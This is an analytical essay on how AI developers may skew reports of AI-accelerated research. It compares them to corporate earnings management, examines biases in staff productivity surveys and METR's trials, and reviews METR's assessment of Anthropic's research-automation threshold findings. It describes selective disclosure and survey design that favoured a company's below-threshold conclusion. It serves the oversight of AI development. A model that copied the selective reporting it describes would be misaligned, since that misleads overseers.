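A developer may also be silent because it has no good estimate. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result or has none to report. Measurements of research speedup are often inconclusive, so a developer could hide a bad result in the same way.

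Audiences also tend to be too trusting. In the experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI developers' reports get very little feedback, since they rarely learn what a missing figure was.

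### Companies adjust their profits to suit the audience

Accounting offers better data than AI on whether companies skew their figures. A company's profit differs from the cash it takes in because accountants make adjustments called *accruals*. For example, a company can count a sale before the customer pays, and it has to estimate how many customers will never pay. Researchers estimate the accruals they would expect from a company's sales and industry, and treat the rest as discretionary. The result is an estimate, but it can show whether profits are unusually high or low at convenient times.

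American companies have a reason to look unprofitable when they ask for protection from imports. *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (Jones, 1991) found that managers used accruals to lower reported earnings while the US International Trade Commission was investigating.

In *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017) found the same among EU companies that had accused foreign competitors of selling at unfairly low prices. The effect was larger when accounting data directly influenced the size of the tariff. In QSB Insight's *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*, an interview about the preliminary results, Michael Welker put the unexplained part of profits at about +1% of assets in the baseline years and −1% in the years of supposed injury, which made the companies' decline look worse by about 2% of assets. When officials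 later reviewed whether the tariffs were helping, the companies had a reason to show an improvement, and the unexplained part of their profits rose.

Godsell and colleagues found that companies raising money from investors lowered their reported earnings less, and Welker reported a weaker effect at companies with publicly traded shares. Having investors as a second audience reduced the distortion, but there is no reason to think it eliminated it.

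Companies selling shares for the first time have the opposite incentive. Teoh, Welch and Wong (1998), in *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, studied 1,649 American companies that went public between 1980 and 1992. In the year of the offering, the median company's discretionary accruals raised its profits by an amount equal to 4.0% of its previous year's assets. By the third year after the offering, the median was close to zero.

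Shares in the companies with the highest discretionary accruals also did worse afterwards. Investors who bought shares in the quarter of companies with the most aggressive accounting, a few months after the first annual accounts, earned about 14% over the next three years, compared with 39% for the most conservative quarter. Teoh and colleagues warn that this does not prove intent. Managers may have been sincerely too optimistic or gone public when business happened to be unusually good. A company that has just raised a lot of money may also have unusual accruals because it is growing quickly. *Earnings management and the underperformance of seasoned equity offerings* (1998), by the same researchers, found lower returns after aggressive accounting at companies selling further shares.

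Chief financial officers think companies misrepresent earnings in both directions. IR Magazine's *One in five firms intentionally misrepresents earnings, say CFOs* (2016) describes a survey of 375 CFOs, who estimated that as many as a fifth of companies misrepresent their earnings while staying within accounting rules. They believed that most of these companies overstate their earnings, but about a third understate them.

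### Clustering near a threshold

If companies adjust their figures to reach a target, unusually many should meet it by a small margin. *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997) found this pattern around zero profit, with surprisingly few companies reporting small losses and surprisingly many reporting small profits.

Gibbs, Simcoe and Waguespack (2022), in *Does Earnings Management Matter for Strategy Research?*, estimated that about 15% of annual results at American public companies from 1992 to 2018 had moved from a loss to a profit. Some of this shift could reflect real effort, because people work harder when a goal is within reach. To separate effort from manipulation, they repeated the analysis with cash flow, which is harder to manipulate, and found a shift of only about 4%. They concluded that manipulation explained most of the difference.

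The pattern can also change over time. *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared* (Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson, 2015) found that it vanished in the United States soon after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts. *Kinked accounting?* (Chardonnens and Wallmeier, 2024) found that it has persisted in Europe, which adopted a narrower reform. The same paper also found that the American decline was gradual, and other research dates its start to the 1990s, so the law may not be the only cause.

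A single result near a threshold is weak evidence of manipulation. Suppose that, without any adjustments, 100 companies would report tiny losses and 100 would report tiny profits. If 40 of the first group adjust their results upwards, 60 companies will report tiny losses and 140 tiny profits. Statisticians would easily notice the imbalance, but 100 of the 140 companies with tiny profits would have adjusted nothing. Likewise, METR's calculation of 1.97 for one indicator at Anthropic, just below the threshold of 2, is not by itself evidence of manipulation. If a company's research is speeding up, its honest estimates will probably pass through 1.97 on the way to 2.

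### What to look for at AI developers

If AI developers respond to incentives as other companies do, they should report different quantities to different audiences. A researcher could test this by collecting every figure a developer publishes about AI's role in its research and recording the quantity, date and intended audience. The share of code written by AI and the multiple by which code output has grown should appear more often in sales presentations, and the pace of capability progress more often in safety documents. Some of this difference would exist without the incentive, because Anthropic's framework defines its threshold by the pace of progress. Different estimates of the same quantity for the same month, given to two audiences, would be stronger evidence.

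A developer's estimates should also rise around share sales and fall when crossing a threshold would be expensive. A test would need to allow for real improvements in the models, much as accounting researchers allow for a company's sales growth, and could use outside estimates of progress as the comparison. A developer would fit the pattern if its own figures rose faster than those outside estimates just before it sold shares, and more slowly just before a costly threshold determination.

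Changes to baselines and definitions provide another test. If developers revise them for neutral reasons, some revisions should bring a threshold closer and others should move it further away. Both of Anthropic's July changes made a threshold harder to cross, but two changes made at the same time are too few to establish a pattern.

A developer that withholds a figure only to protect its methods from rivals should be willing to release it once those methods are obsolete. If it still refuses years later, that explanation becomes less convincing.

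Clustering below a threshold will take longer to detect. If five developers reported as often as Anthropic, two to four times a year, and gave a precise speedup each time, they would take two and a half to five years to produce 50 estimates. Phrases such as "less than two" would not be usable in this test.

The comparison with accounting is limited because companies report profits under common rules and auditors check them, whereas AI developers mostly define their own measures. This gives developers more room to distort a figure, but also makes innocent differences between figures more likely. Farrell and Gibbons assume one speaker who knows the truth and has no reputation to protect. But at an AI developer, the sales staff and the safety staff may each choose a sensible figure without consulting each other, and perhaps neither knows how much AI has sped up the research.

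Accounting researchers can also learn from later events. A company that counts sales too early must eventually collect the cash or admit that it can't. A developer that misjudges AI's contribution may never be corrected this way, because its later results will not show how fast the research would have gone without AI.

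## How staff surveys can push an estimate up or down

Nobody can observe how fast a developer's research would have gone without AI, so developers often ask their staff to guess. Surveys take little effort, and staff can judge things that don't appear in any log, such as whether a model has good taste in research ideas. Anthropic has asked staff how much more they produce with AI and whether a new model could do an entry-level researcher's job. The ability to do that job was the lower research-automation threshold in its safety framework until February 2026.

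Whoever runs a survey decides whom to ask, how to word the questions, which answers to offer, whom to contact again and how to combine the replies into one figure. Any of these decisions can raise or lower the result, even if nobody intends it. Respondents can also be wrong for different reasons. An employee who exaggerates how useful the company's product is, because the boss may see the answer, shows *motivated bias*. Someone who sincerely thinks they waited twenty minutes for a bus when they waited ten is *miscalibrated*. Making answers anonymous might remove the employee's reason to exaggerate, but it would not correct miscalibration.

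### The programmers who felt faster

METR's randomised trial of early 2025 is the best-known evidence that people misjudge what AI does for them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. In it, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They defined each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on it, so they could not switch to tasks that AI happened to do well.

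The programmers forecast that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%, but AI had actually increased the time by 19%. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, when they had worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

Motivated bias probably doesn't explain much of this error. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour whether or not they used AI. Becker and colleagues also gave outside experts a detailed description of the trial and asked them to predict the result. Machine learning experts, some of whom worked for leading AI developers, predicted that AI would shorten tasks by 38%. Economists, who had much less reason to promote AI, predicted 39%.

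The slowdown result is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and only 44% of them had used Cursor, the main coding tool, before. They also knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and had strict standards, which left less room for AI to help. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would fail in this one. The trial is still useful evidence of how wrong people's impressions can be.

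In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time the returning programmers finished tasks in 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones in 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

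The real speedup was probably larger, because programmers had kept back tasks to do with AI. One participant described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Suppose a programmer has one such task and nine two-hour tasks that AI shortens by only 5%. AI would cut the time needed for all ten from 38 hours to about 19. But if the programmer submits only the nine small tasks, METR will measure a saving of 5%.

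The second trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants were less likely to complete a task if they could not use AI for it, and one completed none of those tasks. Others did something else while an agent worked on a task, so they struggled to say how long the task had taken. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR said that recent models cause "material acceleration" but that this kind of trial had become unreliable. Developers have therefore lost the best outside check on their surveys while staff are reporting much larger gains.

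### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR tried to ask better questions by surveying workers about how AI had changed the value of their work as well as its speed. The 349 technical workers surveyed included engineers, academics, founders and some of METR's own staff. Their median estimate was a factor of 3 for speed but only 1.4 to 2 for value.

METR gives an example of how this gap can arise. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken her 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI helps with nothing else, her week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks without it: 0.9 for the other work and 3 for the website. She could truthfully report an almost fourfold speedup. But without AI she would never have spent three weeks on a website, and her research may have barely advanced.

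The wording of the value questions also affected the answers. METR asked, for instance, how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR had written two of its three value questions to produce roughly matching answers, but the answers differed noticeably. The highest of the three medians was about 40% above the lowest. Two companies with identical staff and tools could therefore get very different figures if each asked a different one of these questions.

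When asked one version of the question, the median respondent said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. METR's first trial was under way in March 2025, and AI was slowing its participants down, though they believed it was saving them time. METR points out that the 1.3 survey respondents now remember is close to the speedup those programmers thought they were getting. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than time, so its respondents may have been right about their own work. Still, the similarity to a mistaken belief is a reason to doubt the figure of 2 as well.

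METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suggests that they may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the overestimation that its trial had revealed. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have fewer opportunities to switch to tasks that it does well. METR weakly favors the explanation that knowing about the trial made their estimates more accurate. If so, developers could improve their own surveys with little effort by telling staff about the trial first. But this warning might push answers too low, since nobody knows how much people overestimate with today's tools.

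Very high answers held up poorly when METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could find published work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR believed that agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one of the seven cases, and even there it suspected that quantity had grown more than value. Selection may also have affected the overall figures, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with unusual views on AI may have been more likely to respond.

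### From 50% to fourfold at Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said Claude had raised their productivity by 50%, and they recalled a gain of 20% a year earlier. Anthropic recruited just over half of them through posts in internal chat channels and the rest by messaging 207 people directly, 31% of whom replied. It warned that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond, and that memories of the previous year may be unreliable. The answers were also not anonymous, so staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits.

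Anonymity matters here because Claude is the company's main product, and an employee who calls it useless is criticising colleagues' work. Nobody knows how much reluctance to do that raised the average. Anthropic thought a 67% rise in merged code changes per engineer, after it adopted Claude Code, roughly corroborated the survey. But programmers can split the same work into more changes, and Becker and colleagues criticised earlier studies for relying on such counts. Staff also said they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it, so some of the 50% may have come from low-priority tasks like the academic's website.

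By March 2026 the figure was much larger. Anthropic reported that the median respondent among 130 research staff estimated producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The model's system card gave the geometric mean, which was also about four. A few huge answers affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. For answers of 1, 4 and 16, the geometric mean is 4 and the ordinary average is 7. So Anthropic's way of averaging the answers did not inflate the result.

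It is much less clear what the staff thought they were estimating. Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had not published the question or how long people spent answering it. Staff may have meant that AI's help was worth as much as having four times as many employees. That would be a smaller gain than everyone working four times as fast, because some work has to happen in sequence and larger teams spend more time coordinating. Or, like the academic with the website, they may have meant only that last week's work would have taken far longer without AI. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff have been answering in roughly this way, which would make their estimates too high.

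Ryan Greenblatt, who made Redwood's objection, guessed with low confidence that the true uplift was about 1.55x. He also thought that well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail would give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. Kwa's later estimate of 2.5x falls between those two figures. Greenblatt wrote that believing in a fourfold uplift would shorten his median forecast for AI that can automate coding from four years away to about 1.3 years.

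Anthropic had written that it took the fourfold figure seriously and found it consistent with its own experience, but Greenblatt could not tell how much the company believed it. Anthropic later gave more details about the survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same factor as the programmers in METR's first trial, the fourfold figure would fall to about 2.7. The right correction could be larger or smaller, since the staff had better tools and probably far more practice with them. In Anthropic's favour, the company gave the figure to safety reviewers in April as well as to a general audience in June. A smaller figure would have been more convenient in April, when the company was arguing that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold.

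### The survey behind the Opus 4.6 determination

A company that surveys its staff about a safety threshold has a reason to hope for low answers. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability that the company could no longer use them to show it was below the threshold. In one test, with experimental tooling, the model made a program run 427 times as fast, and Anthropic had considered a 300-fold improvement equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic therefore based its determination mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's February report, includes some of the survey's unpublished wording.

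Anthropic's choice of participants probably lowered the estimates. Its previous surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, but this one included staff in general research and maintenance roles. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. METR especially doubted that such people could judge what a model might do with better tools.

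Participants knew what their answers were for. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", referring to the stricter safety level it associated with the threshold, and explained in the opening sentence that the results would help it rule that level in or out. The most important question was in a table labelled as covering entry-level researcher capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not think it inappropriate to mention the purpose, but thought the title and opening could make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled out ASL-4. The table's label is harder to defend, because anyone who read it learned what their employer expected.

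The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who saw a 1% chance that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher had to give the same answer as one who saw a 45% chance. If all 16 had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR considered this a significant flaw because the company was using the answers to argue that a risk was very low.

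The answers changed considerably after the company contacted some of the participants again:

| Could the model replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely with three months of improvements | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic followed up with all five people whose first answers suggested that the model might be at the threshold. It had good reason to query some of them, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as that the model would probably fail at week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But it questioned only these five, and any of the other 11 might also have misread the question.

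Rechecking only one kind of answer distorts a count even when everyone is honest. Suppose 30 of 100 employees think a model could do the job, the other 70 think it couldn't, and one in ten of each group ticks the wrong box. Three of the 30 will say no by mistake and seven of the 70 will say yes, so 34 people will say yes. If the company rechecks only those 34, the seven will correct themselves and the count will fall to 27. Rechecking everyone would produce the true figure of 30.

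METR noted that staff might also feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five staff members involved, and it classed the issue as minor.

Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. It disclosed to METR that one of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true, but METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. Fifteen noes and one missing answer would probably have led to the same determination, so Anthropic gained little from the error. METR also expected the company to correct its report. Anthropic had already published the original split of 11, 3 and 2 in the body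 of the system card, so careful readers could see that the zero came from the follow-up.

### A sound conclusion from a weak survey

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. However, it relied heavily on evidence outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. A developer can't point to months of public use if it keeps a model private, as Anthropic soon did with Mythos Preview.

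METR also questioned whether the survey asked about the right thing, since AI could greatly speed up progress without fully automating research. Even a perfectly accurate answer about whether AI could replace entry-level researchers would leave out part of the risk.

Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could after three months of better tooling. Anthropic wrote that it suspected follow-up conversations with respondents would lower these numbers, as they had for Opus 4.6, but that it had not held any this time. Publishing the unadjusted answers along with that suspicion was an improvement because it let readers decide how much to discount them.

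Five of 16 people gave a high answer for Opus 4.6, and five of 18 later did so for a considerably more capable model. Samples this small can easily miss such an improvement. Even if Anthropic had picked its 16 participants at random, five high answers would fit anywhere from about 11% to 59% of all staff holding that view.

### Motive or mistake?

The likely errors in both kinds of survey favored Anthropic. Its staff probably overstated their productivity, which made the product look better, and the design of the threshold survey made it seem less likely that the model had crossed the threshold, which spared the company some work. Motivated bias would produce this pattern, but miscalibration alone could explain the productivity estimates, since the programmers in METR's trial made the same mistake without working for an AI developer. The flaws in the threshold survey could also come from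 ordinary expectations. A team that expects a model to fall short will naturally ask what it lacks and question surprising answers. METR was reviewing a claim that risk was low, so it had most reason to look for flaws that made the risk seem lower.

Anthropic's checks on success stories had a similar weakness. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some staff claimed that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. The company acknowledged that focusing on positive claims introduced some selection bias. It did not describe also looking for contributions that staff had failed to credit to the model.

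A developer could test whether a survey's stated purpose affects the answers. It could give all staff the same questions, but name the threshold in the title for a randomly chosen half and use a neutral title for the other half. Ordinary miscalibration should affect both halves equally, so a clear difference between their answers would show that the title had influenced people.

### How METR would improve the surveys

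For surveys about thresholds, METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people give any percentage. It also asked for more participants, neutral wording, and a clearer account of what access participants had to the model and for how long. It suggested that Anthropic could rely less on surveys by tracking how efficient its methods are becoming and how much it spends on each input to research. Such measures might reveal an acceleration earlier.

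Surveying more people would reduce the influence of a few odd answers, but it would not remove an error that everyone shares, such as confusing speed with value. For productivity surveys, METR therefore recommends defining the quantity carefully and asking about value. It also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity at the company, rather than individual engineers and researchers. Managers can see what a whole team delivers, but those who approved the spending on AI have their own reason to think it worked.

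Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means than from a representative sample, and would ideally have an outside body question them. Anthropic has said that future research would benefit from anonymous answers, but a company can't follow up with people it can't identify. An outside body could keep the names from the company and follow up with a random sample of all respondents.

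The company could also decide before the survey what result would mean that a model had crossed the threshold. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic said only that it would broadly expect "many affirmative responses" about such a model, so it could decide how to interpret five affirmative responses out of 16 after seeing the result.

METR also wants to survey the same people repeatedly. In March 2027 it could compare the gains they report with the gains they forecast a year earlier, when the median forecast was 2.5. People may answer more carefully if they know someone will make this comparison, though a match would not prove that the gains were real.

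## Anthropic's finding of less than a doubling, and METR's check of it

Anthropic can also judge AI's contribution from how quickly its models' scores are rising, without asking its staff. In April 2026 the scores were already rising faster than before, but the company described AI's effect on its pace of progress as "well short of" a doubling. By November it had told prospective shareholders that it met its threshold for a doubling. Between those dates, it let METR spend eleven weeks examining its internal data, which gives outsiders an unusually good chance to compare what a developer published with what it believed.

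### April: a steeper trend, credited to people

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its models' capabilities had begun to improve faster. It attributed this mainly to human research and found that the model had not crossed the research-automation threshold.

Rising scores can show that progress has sped up, but not why. AI might be doing more of the research, the staff might have had a very good idea, or the company might have trained one unusually large model. If the large model was the cause, the pace should soon fall back. Suppose a company's models score 100, 105, 110 and then 125 on some index, at six-month intervals. If the next two score 130 and 135, the company made a single jump and then returned to its old pace, but if they score 140 and 155, it has a new pace. In April, Mythos Preview was the latest point, and the public couldn't yet tell whether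 it was a single jump or the start of a new pace.

The timing supported Anthropic's explanation. Most of the research behind a model happens before the model exists, so researchers have only older, weaker AI to help them. Amodei had put AI's effect at about 5% in the summer of 2025. According to Brinsa, METR later judged that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. Much of the work on Mythos Preview presumably took place around that time.

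The staff survey in the same system card doesn't contradict the finding either. If the fourfold productivity estimate is taken at face value as researcher uplift, Greenblatt's exponent gives a research speedup of 2.14 times. If training compute and better methods contribute equally, as in the example, capability progress would then be 1.57 times as fast as before. That is less than a doubling, though perhaps not "well short of" it.

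By the summer, Anthropic's researchers had been using Mythos Preview for months, so the company could no longer assume that AI had contributed little to its newest models.

### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, covered February to July. Benzinga (2026) reported the company's view that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic also said it was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to register further improvement. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, noted that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with "noticeably less conviction".

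The private version of the report, which METR read, was more specific. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used this version to calculate a figure of 1.97 for one leading indicator, which led it to prefer "roughly two".

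Anthropic therefore left out both its belief that the estimate was probably too high, which would have supported the public wording, and its belief that the true figure might exceed 2, which would have undermined it. Omitting the central estimate was more serious, because "not yet by a factor of 2" is true of both 1.2 and 1.97. A developer at 1.2 may be years from its threshold, while one at 1.97 may cross it before its next report.

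Well-informed outsiders had expected a speedup closer to 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. When METR published its findings in November, Cotra, who works there but did not take part in the project, called them the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. A reader who had seen Anthropic's central estimate in August could have learned much of this twelve weeks earlier.

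The public wording was also unclear about which quantity had not doubled. Benzinga described a research speedup, but Anthropic defines its threshold by the pace of capability progress. If 1.97 were a research speedup, the pace in the equal-contributions example would be only about 1.5 times the old one, well below Anthropic's threshold. METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, which suggests that the indicator was closer to measuring the pace.

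Anthropic published two more estimates in the autumn. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and that the card for a Haiku model, one of the company's smaller models, put it at about 1.7. Like "less than 2", "at least 1.5" gives only one end of a range. Together, the two bounds put the company's estimate between 1.5 and 2, provided that both describe the same quantity.

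| When | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic, Mythos Preview system card | "Well short of" a doubling |
| August | Anthropic, public Risk Report | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic, private Risk Report | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| September | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Autumn | Anthropic, Haiku system card | About 1.7 |
| November | METR, from benchmark scores | 1.9 |
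| November | METR, from all its evidence | About 2 |

The August figure of just below 2 and the autumn figure of about 1.7 may rest on different indicators. The autumn figure also rose to 1.9 when METR added more of Anthropic's recent internal models, so the drop doesn't mean that the company slowed down.

### What METR could and could not see

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and saw data on headcount and on how employees used AI.

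METR described the access as unprecedented. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists measurements from pretraining, in which a model first learns from a huge amount of text, and from reinforcement learning, in which it later practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. The list also includes the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts for a future model.

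METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had recorded. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, though Brinsa writes that METR still got more access than it had expected. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through the work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, which makes it less likely that Anthropic was suppressing an unwelcome answer, but the company being assessed still decided what the assessment would cover.

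Bot Mutiny also lists several things that could have affected METR's independence. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised a company's redactions. Most of these pressures would tend to make METR gentler with Anthropic, so they are not a good reason to dismiss a finding that contradicted the company's published position.

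### From benchmark scores to "about twice as fast"

METR found that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's combined benchmark measure, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result is less certain than this interval suggests. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are. If a student's exam mark rises from 50% to 75% in one year and from 75% to 90% in the next, their learning has slowed down if the last questions are only slightly harder than the others, but sped up if they are far harder. When METR tried alternative assumptions about the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean that Anthropic had barely accelerated, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives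 fitted the data about equally well.

The dates of the models can matter as much as their scores. If two models score 10 points apart and reached employees six months apart, the pace is 20 points a year. Dating the older model by its public launch, two months after employees got it, would shrink the gap to four months and raise the apparent pace to 30 points a year. METR could avoid this problem because Anthropic told it when each model, including those never released, became available to most employees.

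Frequent releases can also look like acceleration. When Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had sped up, it prepared the data in four ways, one of which fills in the days between record-setting releases so that a busier schedule doesn't register as faster progress. At least for its own data, all four led to the same broad conclusions.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that some of the later rise isn't real and 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores misleading and 1.9 the better estimate for Anthropic.

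Combining companies can also exaggerate an acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic was becoming a bigger part of it. The figure of 1.4 is therefore a useful warning about the benchmark data, but it isn't a more neutral estimate of what happened inside Anthropic.

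In April it was still unclear whether there had been a single jump at Mythos or a lasting change of pace. The unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely.

METR based its overall conclusion on more than the AECI. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and faster progress on tasks that someone can grade may not carry over to deciding what to research next.

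### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It confidently ruled out only one alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute.

Interviewees gave several causes for the speedup. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's employees had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. Without such a consensus, a precise figure from either Anthropic or METR would have been hard to believe.

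Research may also have become easier for reasons unrelated to who was doing it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that part of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning, which gave developers a new and productive way to improve their models, so the same effort produced more progress. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to accept that progress responded more strongly to research effort than people had thought.

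Ruling out training compute also leaves open whether the chips that researchers use for experiments contributed to the acceleration. Tadepalli's calculation counts those chips and credits AI with less than half of the acceleration. METR had data on computing power that Tadepalli did not, but Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can't tell how METR would answer Tadepalli's objection.

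Staff gave a far higher figure for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji reactions to vote on how much faster the most capable internal model made them, and the average in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Later voters could see their colleagues' reactions, and people who liked the model may have been more likely to vote.

The twelvefold figure is easier to reconcile with METR's estimate than it looks. If it accurately measured researcher uplift, Greenblatt's exponent would give a research speedup of 3.9, and a pace of 2.5 when methods and training compute contribute equally. If staff overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, like the programmers in METR's first trial, the true uplift would be 8 and the pace 2.1. With an exponent of 0.3, however, even an uplift of 12 gives a pace of only about 1.6. The polls therefore can't settle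 whether Anthropic had doubled its pace.

### Baseline, cause and rounding

Suppose that Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and now gain 19. These numbers are invented, but their ratio comes from METR. Whether a gain of 19 points a year counts as a doubling depends on what it is compared with.

| Comparison | Points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Average pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | 10 | 1.9 |
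| The same average, minus a 5% boost from AI | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| A faster stretch in the company's past | 12 | 1.6 |
| Today's pace without AI, if AI caused 80% of the increase | 11.8 | 1.6 |

The second row adjusts for the help AI was already giving during the earlier period. The threshold is meant to compare Anthropic with a company that gets no significant help from AI, and Amodei estimated AI's boost at about 5% in the summer of 2025. Removing a boost of that size from the baseline brings the ratio to almost exactly 2. Amodei later estimated 10 to 15% for about the same time, which would bring the ratio to between 2.1 and 2.2. These corrections are probably too large, because AI gave less help in 2024 than in 2025.

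The third row reflects Anthropic's July rule that the new pace must be twice the fastest it has sustained without such help, rather than twice the average. METR also warned that Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later increase look bigger. The 12 points are made up, but a fairly small difference in the company's history could move Anthropic from the edge of the threshold to well below it.

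Even careful readers described METR's baseline differently. Cotra compared the latest year with the twelve months before it, while METR's baseline was about nineteen months long. The Associated Press summary that Scripps News carried on November 5 compared Anthropic's speed with "a year ago". The acceleration had already begun by November 2025, so the phrase, taken literally, describes a further doubling that METR did not find.

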